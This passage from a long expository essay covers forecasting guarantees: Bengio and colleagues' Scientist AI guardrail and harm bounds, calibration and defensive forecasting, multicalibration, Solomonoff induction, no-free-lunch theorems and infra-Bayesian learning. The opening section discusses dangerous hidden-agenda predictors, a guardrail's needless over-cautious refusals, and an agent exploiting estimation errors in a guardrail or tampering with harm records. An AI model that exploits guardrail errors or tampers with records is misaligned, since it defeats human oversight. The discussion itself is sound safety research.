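| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss (R is small) | Safety | Argument only |
| Training doesn't greatly increase their share (C is small) | Safety | Argument only |

The paper reports no experiments, so it tests none of these on a working Scientist AI Predictor, but it does propose some tests. To check whether the Predictor understands factual statements, researchers could ask it the same question in the factual form and in the "somebody said" form, or compare its answers across paraphrases and translations. To check C, they could look for signals in training that predict which networks are dangerous.

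R is harder to check. If researchers searched among networks with similar losses and found many dangerous ones, that would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Sampling random networks won't measure R among the accurate predictors people would want to use, because random networks almost never have a low loss. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accordingly describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

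### Is the truth on the list?

Critics of this approach can object that the real world is too complicated for any of the system's theories to be exactly right. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor considers every causal model that someone could write in words, mathematics or computer code, at any length. All known scientific theories qualify. The 2024 paper also suggests that future bounds might need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong with a plan. (The section on whether the comparison class contains anything good looks at what happens when realizability fails.)

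Considering so many theories makes it more plausible that one of them is true, but it also makes the pessimistic guardrail much more cautious. Suppose each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, and the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe. Its prior is then about 2^−1000, and α has to be even smaller. A copy of the true theory could use 50 more bits to add that the action under consideration will cause a disaster. The copy agrees with the true theory on all the data so far, so its posterior remains 2^−50 times the true theory's, which is far above α. The guardrail will therefore refuse the action, however much other data it gets. Schurz faced the same problem with copies of forecasters that reverse the prediction for tomorrow.

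Bengio and colleagues list over-caution first among their open problems. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help, since the demonstrations would rule out some unfounded predictions of harm.

Keeping such copies on the list also has a benefit. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when somebody records it. The two agree while the recording system works, so data from that period cannot separate them, and with a small enough α both are likely to stay on the list. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can refuse even the first attempt. It would be hard to keep this protection while avoiding needless refusals, because both come from guarding against something that has never happened.

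### Cost and imperfect estimates

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over so many theories, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate it, leaving a margin for error and declining to answer when the uncertainty is large. The 2024 paper notes that estimating the pessimistic list would be much harder than estimating the posterior.

An estimated guardrail will have errors that a capable agent could exploit. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio called the fully adversarial case "hopeless", since no guardrail will be perfect. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that training doesn't push the agent towards actions the guardrail can't evaluate reliably. This could help a developer who controls both systems, but not one who adds the guardrail to somebody else's agent.

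Bengio doesn't expect the Predictor to cost much more to train than an ordinary model of the same size, because it can use the same kinds of network and the same raw text. Using an equally capable Predictor to monitor an existing model would roughly double the computing cost. However, the proofs apply only if developers train the Predictor from scratch, and LawZero had raised only about $35 million from philanthropists at the time of the interview. Bengio thought the group would soon have enough money for a proof of concept. LawZero planned to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch, and to continue training existing language models with the new method.

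The second approach gives up the guarantees. Bengio expects early versions to violate some of the proofs' conditions, but he thinks they could still be useful guardrails. To persuade companies to use them, he hopes to show in experiments that the new training makes models more honest without making them less capable.

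## The view that a forecast earns trust by passing tests

If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, neither rain nor a dry day will show whether 30% was right. The harm limits of Bengio and his co-authors depend on realizability, which nobody can confirm. The third view is that a forecast deserves trust to the extent that no test in a chosen set refutes it, which people can check. *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) proposes choosing tests that true probabilities would pass, then building predictors that pass them.

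### A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather

The best-known test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which the statistician Philip Dawid defined in 1982. Experts can fail this test badly. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes Philip Tetlock's findings on ten-year political and economic forecasts from 1985 to 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that occurred 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that occurred 12% of the time.

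David Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting method can be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes, so none is sure to pass a calibration test. A deterministic method always gives the same forecast after the same history. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer repeat Dawid's short argument for Oakes's result in *Defensive Forecasting*. Suppose it rains whenever the forecast probability of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Then it rains after every forecast below 50% and never after the others, so the forecaster can't be calibrated.

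The argument fails if the forecaster may randomise. Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a randomising forecaster can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, on any sequence. As with Hedge, this holds even if the weather depends on anything except today's random draw.

Their later survey gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. If the opponent had to reveal her strategy first, the forecaster could work out the probability of rain each day, round it to the nearest permitted forecast and be almost calibrated. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that, when both players may randomise, moving second gives no advantage in a game like this. The forecaster must therefore have a strategy that does equally well even when the opponent doesn't reveal hers.

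Foster later found an explicit strategy. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and records, for each one, how many more wet days there were than her forecasts implied.

| Forecast | Days used | Wet days implied | Actual wet days | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 6 | −4 |

Today she says 40% with probability two thirds and 50% with probability one third. If she says 40%, rain would worsen her record by raising the excess from 2 to 2.6, but if she says 50%, rain would improve it by reducing the shortfall from 4 to 3.5. Dry weather would do the opposite. With these odds, the gains and losses nearly cancel. The squares of the excess and the shortfall add up to 20 today, and their expected total tomorrow is 20.6 if it rains and 20.5 if it doesn't.

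She can always find a suitable forecast or pair of forecasts. A forecast of 0% can never have a shortfall of wet days, and one of 100% can never have an excess. Her list must therefore contain either a forecast with an excess of exactly zero, which she can use safely, or two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with an excess and the higher with a shortfall. With a finer list and enough days, she can make her calibration error as small as she likes.

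She never looked at a barometer. A good calibration record alone is therefore not evidence of insight, because anyone can produce one by keeping track of past forecasts and outcomes.

With most known methods, halving the average calibration error takes about eight times as many days, whereas Hedge needs four times as many to halve its limit on regret per round. Yuval Dagan and colleagues found a slightly faster calibration method in 2025, but Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, note that no method can reduce calibration error as fast as Hedge reduces its regret limit.

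### Looking for a test that ignorance can't pass

Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of calibration error and refinement. Refinement is the score a forecaster would have had if each of her forecasts had equalled the actual frequency of rain on the days she used it. Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* that we should therefore judge expertise by the Brier score.

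Anyone can remove the calibration error from another person's forecasts. If it has rained on only 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, a listener can say 40% whenever she says 70% and improve on her average Brier score for those days by 0.09. Foster and Hart call this calibeating. The correction takes only arithmetic and relies on the original forecaster's skill in separating days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely.

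We could also check calibration on more kinds of days. If the weather keeps repeating two wet days and then two dry ones, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately. But she fails on the days that follow two dry days, because it always rains then. However, Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a single method can eventually pass every check of this kind that a computer could carry out, on every sequence.

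Sandroni also proved a much more general result. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass a test at least 95% of the time, and the test ends after a fixed number of days, then somebody who knows nothing about the weather can also pass it at least 95% of the time. This holds for any such test, and the proof again uses a minimax argument. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of tests.

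Foster and Vohra describe some ways around this. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that is quick to run but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which probably takes far too much computation. Other researchers compare forecasters with one another. A suitable comparison can identify which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, but if neither knows them, both may still pass.

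In practice, a bad calibration record is a good reason to distrust a forecaster, as with Tetlock's experts. The value of a good record as evidence depends on how the forecaster achieved it. It means more for a physical model that nobody adjusted to past errors than for a system whose developers correct its probabilities every week.

### Forecasting by correcting past mistakes

Vovk and colleagues turned this bookkeeping into a general method called defensive forecasting. They imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets against the forecasts at the odds they imply, never risking more than she has. Large winnings count as evidence against the forecasts because she would be unlikely to win that much if the forecasts were right, just as the stock in the last section was unlikely to rise twentyfold.

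Before each forecast, the sceptic must announce how much she would bet at every possible probability of rain, and the amount must change without jumps as the probability changes. The forecaster can then stop her from ever making money. If she would bet nothing at some probability, he forecasts that one. Otherwise, she would bet on rain at every probability, in which case he forecasts 100%, or on dry weather at every probability, in which case he forecasts 0%. Her bet can't make money at either forecast.

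This forecaster doesn't randomise, so Oakes's theorem still applies to him. When the weather does the opposite of what he says, his forecasts settle close to 50%, some just above and some just below. A smooth test can't separate the two groups, but a decision with a sharp threshold can. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives an example in which dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, and the forecast is always the fraction of wet days so far. This is 50% before every dry day and a little lower before every wet one, so a farmer who harvests only when the forecast is below 50% would harvest on the wet days and stay at home on the dry ones.

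Perdomo and Recht show how to derive an algorithm from a list of tests. We can do it for two. Let e be the day's error, which is the outcome (1 for rain and 0 for dry) minus the forecast p. Let A be the sum of all errors so far, and let B be the sum after multiplying each error by that day's forecast. If A is far from zero, the forecasts are too high or too low overall. B gives more weight to days with high forecasts. After another day, A² + B² changes by

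2e(A + pB) + e²(1 + p²)

The second term is never more than 2. The following rule prevents the first from being positive, whatever the weather does.

1. If A + B is zero or more, forecast 100%. The error can't then be positive.
2. Otherwise, if A is zero or less, forecast 0%. The error can't then be negative.
3. Otherwise, forecast −A/B, which lies between 0 and 1 and makes A + pB zero.

For example, if A is 3 and B is −5, the forecast is 60%. After n days, A² + B² is at most 2n, so after 10,000 days A and B are each within 141 of zero. The average forecast is therefore within 1.4 percentage points of the true fraction of wet days.

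In the dry week from the rain example, this algorithm would have forecast a 100% chance of rain on Monday and 0% from Tuesday on. Its total Brier score would have been 1.00, much better than the 2.79 of the AI that averaged Ana's and Ben's forecasts. In the week when only Thursday was dry, it would have forecast 100% through Thursday and 0% on Friday, and scored 2.00, worse than the AI's 0.59. The algorithm recovers quickly from a run of errors but can't anticipate a change in the weather.

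A badly chosen test can be even easier to satisfy. Suppose a forecaster must name a temperature each day so that the actual temperature is at or below it 90% of the time. She can pass by saying 1,000 degrees on nine days out of ten and −1,000 on the tenth. Perdomo and Recht point out that a defensive forecaster given this test will do much the same, without using any temperature measurements.

### Tests on many groups

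Stronger tests require accuracy within groups. Collina and colleagues use the example of a hospital that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose half of all patients develop it, including 80% of the women and 20% of the men. A model that assigns everyone a 50% risk is calibrated overall, but its predictions are too low for women and too high for men. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a stated list. The groups may overlap, so a list could include women, people over 70 and patients with a high heart rate.

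Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, generalise this idea. They imagine a medical board that receives patient files showing who survived for five years. In some files the outcomes are real, and in others a computer has drawn them at random using the model's probabilities. The model passes if every test in a stated class accepts real and simulated files at rates that differ by at most ε.

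How hard the tests are to pass depends on what the board is allowed to see. The board may have only the files and outcomes, or it may also have the model's prediction for each patient in the files. It may also be able to query the model about other patients, or to read the model's code. When the board sees the predictions for the patients in the files, passing its tests is equivalent to multicalibration on a related list of groups.

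Developers can build such a model by repeatedly finding a test that it fails and adjusting its predictions to fix the failure. Each adjustment brings the predictions closer on average to the true probabilities, so the process must end. If the board sees only the files and predictions, the finished model need only be about 1/ε² times larger than the tests. If the board can also query the model, the required size may grow exponentially with 1/ε². Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in American courts, should at least be able to query the program, because queries allow much stronger tests.

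A model can pass every feasible test and still be wrong. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell them apart. A model that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival will pass, even though it is off by 50 percentage points for each one.

Multicalibration also needs a lot of data. Collina and colleagues report a 2026 result that the number of cases required grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted calibration error. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.1 requires a thousand cases and an error of 0.01 requires a million. With k possible outcomes instead of two, the number grows as 1/ε^(k+1), so five outcomes and an error of 0.1 also require a million. A fixed list of N tests requires far fewer cases, about (ln N)/ε². Multicalibration requires more because it amounts to a very long list of tests.

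### What a person deciding on the forecast can expect

Calibration helps people who have to act on a forecast. If 30% of the patients with a forecast of 30% develop sepsis, the best treatment for a 30% risk is also the best single treatment for that group. Collina and colleagues prove a version of this that allows for error. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the average calibration error is at most ε, a doctor who acts as if every forecast were correct will do at most 2ε worse per patient than with any other rule based on the forecast alone.

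In 2026, Foster and Hart measured regret against every rule that assigns an action to each forecast, and calibration error by the loss the errors cause the person deciding. They showed that the two are equal. They also proved that a forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier score is calibrated by every other bounded proper score, so the forecaster doesn't need to know what the people who use the forecasts stand to gain or lose.

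The promise covers only rules based on the forecast alone, and most doctors know more than the forecast. Suppose treatment always works but does 3 units of harm, while untreated sepsis does 10, so treatment is worthwhile when the risk is above 30%. If the forecast is 50% for everyone, the doctor treats all 100 patients, which does 300 units of harm. If half of them are women and she knows that the risk is 80% for women and 20% for men, she can treat only the women. Treating them does 150 units of harm, and the ten men who develop sepsis add 100, so the total falls by 50. A forecast calibrated separately for men and women would lead her to the same decision even if she didn't know these risks.

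Developers may not need full calibration if they know what people will use the forecasts for. The predictions only need to be right on average over the cases in which they lead to each action, so forecasts for a doctor choosing among three treatments need to pass only three tests, one for each treatment. She would then have no swap regret, meaning she couldn't have done better by replacing one treatment with another every time she used it. Noarov and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that achieves this for many decision makers with different goals at once, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes.

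A doctor may also notice things she can't easily enter into a computer. Collina and colleagues describe a procedure in which she and the model take turns stating a risk until they nearly agree. Each has to be calibrated given both their own forecast and the other's last one. Whenever one of them states a risk far from the other's last one, the average squared error must fall substantially, and this can happen only a limited number of times.

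A doctor and a model may still agree on a poor forecast. Suppose two independent warning signs each occur in half of patients, and sepsis develops exactly when one is present without the other. If the doctor has data on only one sign and the model has data on only the other, both will forecast a 50% risk for every patient and agree immediately, although their combined data would predict every case.

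### Tests in place of rivals?

There is a good case that these are really relative guarantees, with a stated set of tests in place of a stated set of rivals. If a predictor says p, a rival says r and the outcome is y, the difference between their Brier scores is

(y − p)² − (y − r)² = 2(r − p)(y − p) − (r − p)²

Adding this up over all days gives the predictor's regret against that rival. Regret is low if the products (r − p)(y − p) add up to nearly zero, meaning that the outcomes don't tend to fall on the rival's side of the predictor's forecasts. In the week when only Thursday was dry, the products for the AI and Ben add up to 0.08 and the squared gaps between their forecasts add up to 0.04, so the AI's regret is 2 × 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.12.

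Matching a rival is thus one more test that a predictor can pass. For a rival who forecasts c every day, the products add up to cA − B, which the two-test algorithm already keeps small. Over 10,000 days, the algorithm's Brier score is at most 0.04 a day worse than the best constant forecast's. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) showed that the method can match the best guarantees for combining experts, even if the experts adjust their advice in response to the learner's forecast, as long as they adjust it smoothly. In Perdomo and Recht's version for the Brier score, the learner's total score exceeds the best of K experts' by at most half of ln K, or about 3.5 for a thousand experts.

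Calibration, by contrast, requires forecasts to agree with what happened, not to match or beat rival forecasters, so it is a limited kind of truth claim. The difference matters when all the rivals are bad. In a long drought, an AI that averages two forecasters who both keep predicting a 70% chance of rain can have zero regret throughout, but it can't be calibrated. Adding more tests can also bring the forecasts that pass closer to the truth, since only the true probabilities would pass every conceivable test on every group, however small.

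The second argument is weaker than it looks, because no practical set of tests is that large. The first seems right. A truth claim can hold without assumptions about the world because it concerns averages, and a forecaster can make up for an error in one direction with a later error in the other. As Foster and Vohra put it, calibration guarantees that the forecasts will eventually look consistent with past outcomes, not that they will be consistent with future ones. A hospital's record is evidence about next year's patients only if we assume that they will resemble last year's. With that assumption, the record supports a claim about the average risk in each group the hospital tested, but not about any particular patient.

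The tests also need outcomes, so the operator of the chemical plant can't use them to find out what the extra heat would do. The operator can't use a limit on regret for this either.

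## Whether the comparison class contains anything good

Each of the three views relies on a list of rivals, hypotheses or tests that someone has to write. If no rival on the list forecasts well, matching the best of them is little use. If the truth isn't on the list of hypotheses, a limit that assumes it is (an assumption called realizability) can fail. Listing every forecasting method that runs on a computer is an obvious remedy and is mathematically possible, but no computer can run the resulting predictor.

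### A mixture of every forecasting program

There are infinitely many forecasting programs, but we can number them, because each is a finite string of symbols. The mixture proof works with infinitely many experts as long as each has a positive starting weight. A common choice is a weight of about 2^(−k) for a program that is k bits long. On every sequence, the mixture's total log loss then exceeds that program's by at most k ln 2, or about 0.69k.

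This class includes every forecasting method that anyone will ever turn into a program. Sterkenburg explains in his chapter on Solomonoff induction that the mixture also supports a truth claim. If a program could calculate the true probabilities of the process that generates the data, the mixture's forecasts will converge to them with probability 1.

The relative guarantee assumes only that the rival predictors are programs, which is plausible for any method people could write down and follow. The truth claim assumes that nature behaves like a program, and it is hard to say whether it does. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

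With such a large class, the guarantee can take a long time to become useful. Suppose a k-bit program would forecast every day perfectly. Always saying 50% gives a log loss of 0.69 a day, and for the first k days the mixture's guarantee against that program is no better than that. If the program is one megabyte, or 8 million bits, this period lasts about 22,000 years. The mixture could do much better than its guarantee, but only if a shorter program also forecasts well.

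Weighting programs by length also addresses the problem of twins, forecasters that copy a good weather service until today and reverse its forecasts from tomorrow. If a twin needs 20 extra bits to specify the date of the switch, it starts with about a millionth of the service's weight. Their records are identical so far, so that ratio hasn't changed, and the mixture will give the service's forecast for tomorrow far more weight than the twin's.

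However, a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for the twin, the twin could be the shorter program. Switching languages changes each program's length by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. If the translator takes 10,000 bits, the limit on regret rises by at most about 6,900. This increase doesn't affect the average regret over an infinite run, but it can outweigh any record people have had time to collect. Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity makes the mixture reliable, since the proofs only require every program to have some weight.

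### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that no program can do what this mixture does. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find formal rules for inductive reasoning. Putnam thought such rules should eventually detect any pattern a program can generate, and that a computer should be able to follow them. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no predictor can meet both conditions.

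1. Take any forecasting program P.
2. Each day, run P on the weather so far. If it gives rain a probability above 50%, make the day dry. Otherwise, make it rain.
3. A program can carry out step 2, so some program predicts this weather perfectly.
4. P never gives more than 50% to what happens, so its forecasts never converge to the right answers. It loses at least 0.69 a day, and all of this is regret against the program in step 3.

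Dawid's argument about calibration also used weather chosen to contradict each forecast, but there the forecaster could stay calibrated by randomising. Randomising doesn't help here, because the program in step 2 can respond to the average of P's random forecasts, and P is compared with a rival that is right every day.

The mixture over all forecasting programs avoids this result only because nobody can compute it. Some programs run forever without producing a forecast, and no program can list exactly the ones that work. If a possible method must be one a computer can carry out, the mixture doesn't qualify, so Sterkenburg concludes that it isn't the best possible method in the intended sense.

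### Solomonoff's version

Ray Solomonoff proposed a way around this problem in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous a few years later. Their class also includes programs that may never finish. Running such a program longer gives rising estimates of the probability it assigns to a sequence, but we may never know the final value. Its probabilities for rain and no rain may add up to less than 100%, because on some runs it stops producing output. A computer can list all these programs, and their mixture belongs to the same class, so Putnam's argument doesn't apply to it directly.

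The same difficulty arises in forecasting. The probability of rain tomorrow is the probability of the record followed by rain, divided by the probability of the record alone. We can approximate both probabilities from below, but their ratio may go up or down as the estimates improve.

Sterkenburg proves that no computation can approach the forecasts themselves from below. If one could, a program could use it to generate a sequence of wet and dry days. The program would make every day wet until the computation showed that the forecast chance of rain for the next day was above 50%. It would then make that day dry and start again. Solomonoff's predictor is supposed to converge on every sequence that a program can generate, but on this one it would give rain a chance above 50% before infinitely many dry days.

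In practice, a user would have to stop computing and act on the current estimate, without knowing how far it is from the final value. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary forecasting program, and Putnam's argument applies again.

Many researchers still treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal that practical methods should approximate. Sterkenburg objects that every working predictor is an early approximation to it in some programming language, so this standard rules out none of them. He thinks it is more useful to ask which kinds of data a particular method will handle badly.

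Some recent work takes this approach and proves strong results for smaller classes. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) presents fast algorithms with proven limits on their mistakes for highly repetitive sequences. One of its measures of repetitiveness is the size of the sequence after LZ77 compression, which replaces repeated passages with references to earlier copies. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) examines the trade-off between the speed of such algorithms and the range of sequences they can handle.

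### No free lunch

Putnam showed that every forecasting program fails on some sequence that another program predicts. The computer scientist David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems from the 1990s seem to show that all learning methods are equally good, which would be more discouraging.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give an example in which somebody guesses on each of three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. The average across the eight histories is therefore 1.5 errors for every rule, the same as tossing a coin. This includes rules that predict tasty oatmeal after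 tasty oatmeal and rules that predict the opposite.

The average treats all eight histories as equally likely. As explained in the section on Schurz, someone who starts from this assumption never learns from experience. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the theorems therefore assume learning is impossible. Wolpert challenged his critics to justify a different assumption, and they reply that he should first justify his own.

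They accept the weaker conclusion that every method that uses only data fails in some situation where another method succeeds. Putnam's argument is an example of this.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends Solomonoff induction with a bolder reply, arguing that our world is full of structure and that Solomonoff's method assumes only that there is some structure, without specifying which kind. This may be a good defence of the ideal method, but it doesn't help with any program we could run, because by Putnam's argument any such program must fail on some highly structured sequences.

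Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the weaker conclusion is no threat to most machine learning, because most standard methods need a model as well as data. The user supplies this model, which is a set of hypotheses or a prior over them. Cross-validation, for example, tests candidate methods on data held back from training and picks the one that does best. Learning theory can show that, relative to a chosen model, this is better than picking the one that does worst, although Wolpert had pointed out that it is no better when averaged over all situations.

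On this account, each use of a method needs an assumption about its own subject, but the uses don't all have to share one assumption about the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that these local assumptions need support too, and that the support will rest on further assumptions. The advantage is that people can discuss local assumptions with some knowledge of the subject, which they can't do for the assumption that the universe is friendly to learning. For example, a doctor can say whether a list of risk factors for sepsis has left out something important.

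Data can also show that a whole class of classifiers is bad. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives the example of an underwater camera that counts seabass. If the pictures are independent draws from a fixed source and the class is simple enough, every classifier's error rate on the training pictures will probably be close to its error rate on new ones. With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 pictures, Hoeffding's inequality implies at least a 95% chance that the two rates differ by less than 2.4 percentage points for all the classifiers at once. If even the best classifier gets 40% of the training pictures wrong, the developer has good reason to try another class.

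This doesn't work if the class is flexible enough to fit any set of labels, or if somebody moves the camera to another river. With an online guarantee, there is no such warning in advance. The best expert's record shows how good the class has been so far, but its performance may change.

### Wolpert against Schurz

Wolpert has also used his theorems to criticise Schurz's justification of induction. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he argues that the theorems don't depend on treating all histories as equally likely. Every method would also do equally well on average over all possible priors, because if some priors favour one method, others must favour its rival.

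In his reply, *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), Schurz argues that averaging over all priors amounts to adopting a uniform prior one level up. He is right, but his example is poor. He treats every chance of rain between 0 and 100% as equally likely, which gives rain a 50% chance on the first day. But if that unknown chance stays the same from day to day, rain on the first day raises the probability of rain on the second to two thirds, so someone with this prior does learn. Wolpert's average covers all priors over whole sequences of weather, which makes every sequence equally likely and so rules out learning.

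The theorems are consistent with the guarantee for Hedge, because the guarantee limits the gap between methods on each sequence, and an average over sequences doesn't show those gaps. Consider 100 days of weather and two experts, one who always predicts rain and one who never does. Averaged over all possible sequences, both experts and a learner using Hedge make 50 errors each. But if every day is dry, the expert who always predicts rain makes 100 errors, while the learner's expected number of errors is never more than 5.9 above the better expert's. The tradeoff is that on more typical sequences, the learner usually makes a few more errors than the better expert. Picking the better expert for each sequence gives only 46 errors on average.

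Wolpert accepts that such "head-to-head" advantages exist but says that, in the usual form of Bayesian decision theory, they are no reason to prefer a method. Schurz thinks they are a reason, because his method does well in regular worlds and limits its losses in others. He adds that if every infinite sequence is equally likely, the worlds in which his method clearly beats inferior ones have a total probability of zero, even though there are infinitely many of them, and he sees no reason to rule those worlds out from the start.

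Someone with a prior she trusts should use the method it favours, so Wolpert has a point. But his average can't be an objection to Hedge for someone who has no such prior. If all methods make the same number of errors on average, she gives up nothing on that average by choosing one with a small worst-case gap. (This applies to counting errors. On the Brier score, always saying 50% has the best average.)

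Wolpert's last example is a prior under which cross-validation does worse than chance, while the opposite method, which picks whatever tested worst, does better. He concludes that no method can be sure to succeed whenever any method does. Schurz answers that his theorem covers only accessible methods, and that the learner could add the opposite method to her pool. This answers the example, but the value of the guarantee then depends on somebody having thought of the right method.

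### When every hypothesis is false

Even when every forecaster in the pool is poor, a method can do worse than they do. A reader discussing Steinhardt's defence of online learning gave the example of two horses, A and B, that take turns winning. One expert always backs A and the other always backs B, so each is right half the time.

The example compares two bettors. One, whom the reader calls a Bayesian, follows the expert with more successes so far and tosses a coin when the experts are tied. They are tied before every odd-numbered race, so he is right half the time in those races. Before every even-numbered race, the expert who was right in the previous race leads, so the Bayesian follows that expert, who is then wrong. He therefore picks the winner in only 25% of all races.

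The other bettor picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and halves an expert's weight after each error. She is right half the time when the weights are equal and a third of the time otherwise, or in about 42% of races overall. If she instead cuts the weight by only 10% after each error, she is right in 48.7% of races. With the learning rate recommended for Hedge over 10,000 races, she is right in 49.7%, almost as often as the experts.

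The Bayesian's trouble comes partly from how he turns probabilities into bets. Suppose one of his hypotheses gives A a 90% chance of winning every race, the other gives B the same chance, and the two horses alternate wins, starting with A. He gives A a 50% chance at first, 82% after A wins, and 50% again after B wins. His total log loss never exceeds either hypothesis's by more than 0.69, as the mixture proof guarantees even when both are false. But his log loss averages 1.20 a race, compared with 0.69 for always saying 50%, and if he backs the likelier horse, he will be right only 25% of the time.

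The reader who gave the example acknowledged that any sensible method should notice a simple alternation. If one of the experts predicted the alternation, that expert would soon have nearly all the weight. The example stands for patterns too complicated for any expert in the pool to predict. Such patterns can occur even if, as another reader objected, the world is rarely designed to make a method fail.

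A predictor can also become very confident in a false hypothesis. If A wins two races, B wins the next and the pattern repeats, then after 30 races the odds are more than 3 billion to one in favour of the hypothesis that A has a 90% chance in every race, although A has won only two thirds of them. The harm bound of Bengio and colleagues does not protect against this kind of error. If the cooling system at the chemical plant has a fault that none of the operator's three theories describes, the true risk of an accident could be higher than any of them predicts.

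### Hypotheses about part of the world

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) that we should never expect an AI in open-ended use to have the exact truth among its hypotheses, because the world it has to describe contains the AI itself and other systems at least as complex. They favour infra-Bayesianism, an approach developed largely by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, in which a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open.

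Even Solomonoff's predictor has difficulty with partial patterns. If a program of k bits generates a whole sequence, the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong outcomes add up to at most about 0.69k, however long the sequence. Suppose instead that only every second bit follows a pattern, repeating the bit before it, as in 00110000. Earlier researchers had shown that the probability given to the wrong outcome on the repeated bits tends to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, prove that these probabilities can still add up to infinity.

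In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), a hypothesis assigns each action a set of probability distributions over what might happen next. Each round, nature can choose any distribution in the set, and the choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The hypothesis is true if nature always chooses from the set. An agent that wants a guarantee values each action by the worst distribution the hypothesis allows.

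For example, one hypothesis might be that horse A has at least a 70% chance of winning every odd-numbered race, with no constraint on the even-numbered ones. If each pair of races is a round and backing a winner pays $1, a bettor who knew this hypothesis was true could guarantee an average of at least 70 cents a round by backing A in the first race. Appel and Kosoy define regret as how far an agent falls short of that guaranteed value. They don't measure regret against the best action in hindsight because, in some problems of this kind, that regret must grow exponentially with the number of steps in each round.

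The forecasting algorithm works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who reliably makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts stray outside what the hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor who kept winning would eventually have more than that total, which is impossible, so the forecasts can't keep straying from a true hypothesis. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 5% chance of failure, the total error over any number of rounds is at most 10.6, where each round's error is at most 1. A Bayesian who assumes full realizability gets a limit of about the same size.

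The market also needs a pessimistic bettor. Suppose a true hypothesis implies that a slot machine pays at least 70 cents on average. The machine pays 80 cents, but the market keeps forecasting 90. This forecast is consistent with the hypothesis but would attract the agent to the machine for the wrong reason. The pessimistic bettor makes money whenever the market overestimates rewards, so the overestimates can't continue indefinitely.

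Appel and Kosoy use these forecasts to choose actions, and prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds in two standard kinds of problem. In one, where an agent moves between a limited number of states, the best earlier bound on regret grew with the number of rounds to the power of two thirds. Over a million rounds, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. However, their algorithm takes too much computation to be practical, and nobody knows whether a fast one could achieve the same rate.

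Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple one-step decisions with a limited number of outcomes. In a test where the agent had no basis for assigning probabilities to some possibilities, it had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents. This shows that software can carry out the calculations, but the agent is still far from one that could act in the open-ended settings that motivate the theory.

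Partial hypotheses make realizability much easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy, because the hypothesis that anything can happen is always true but guarantees nothing. The list therefore still has to contain a true statement specific enough to act on. An engineer at the chemical plant might be able to supply one, such as a pressure below which the reactor vessel won't burst, without a complete theory of the plant.

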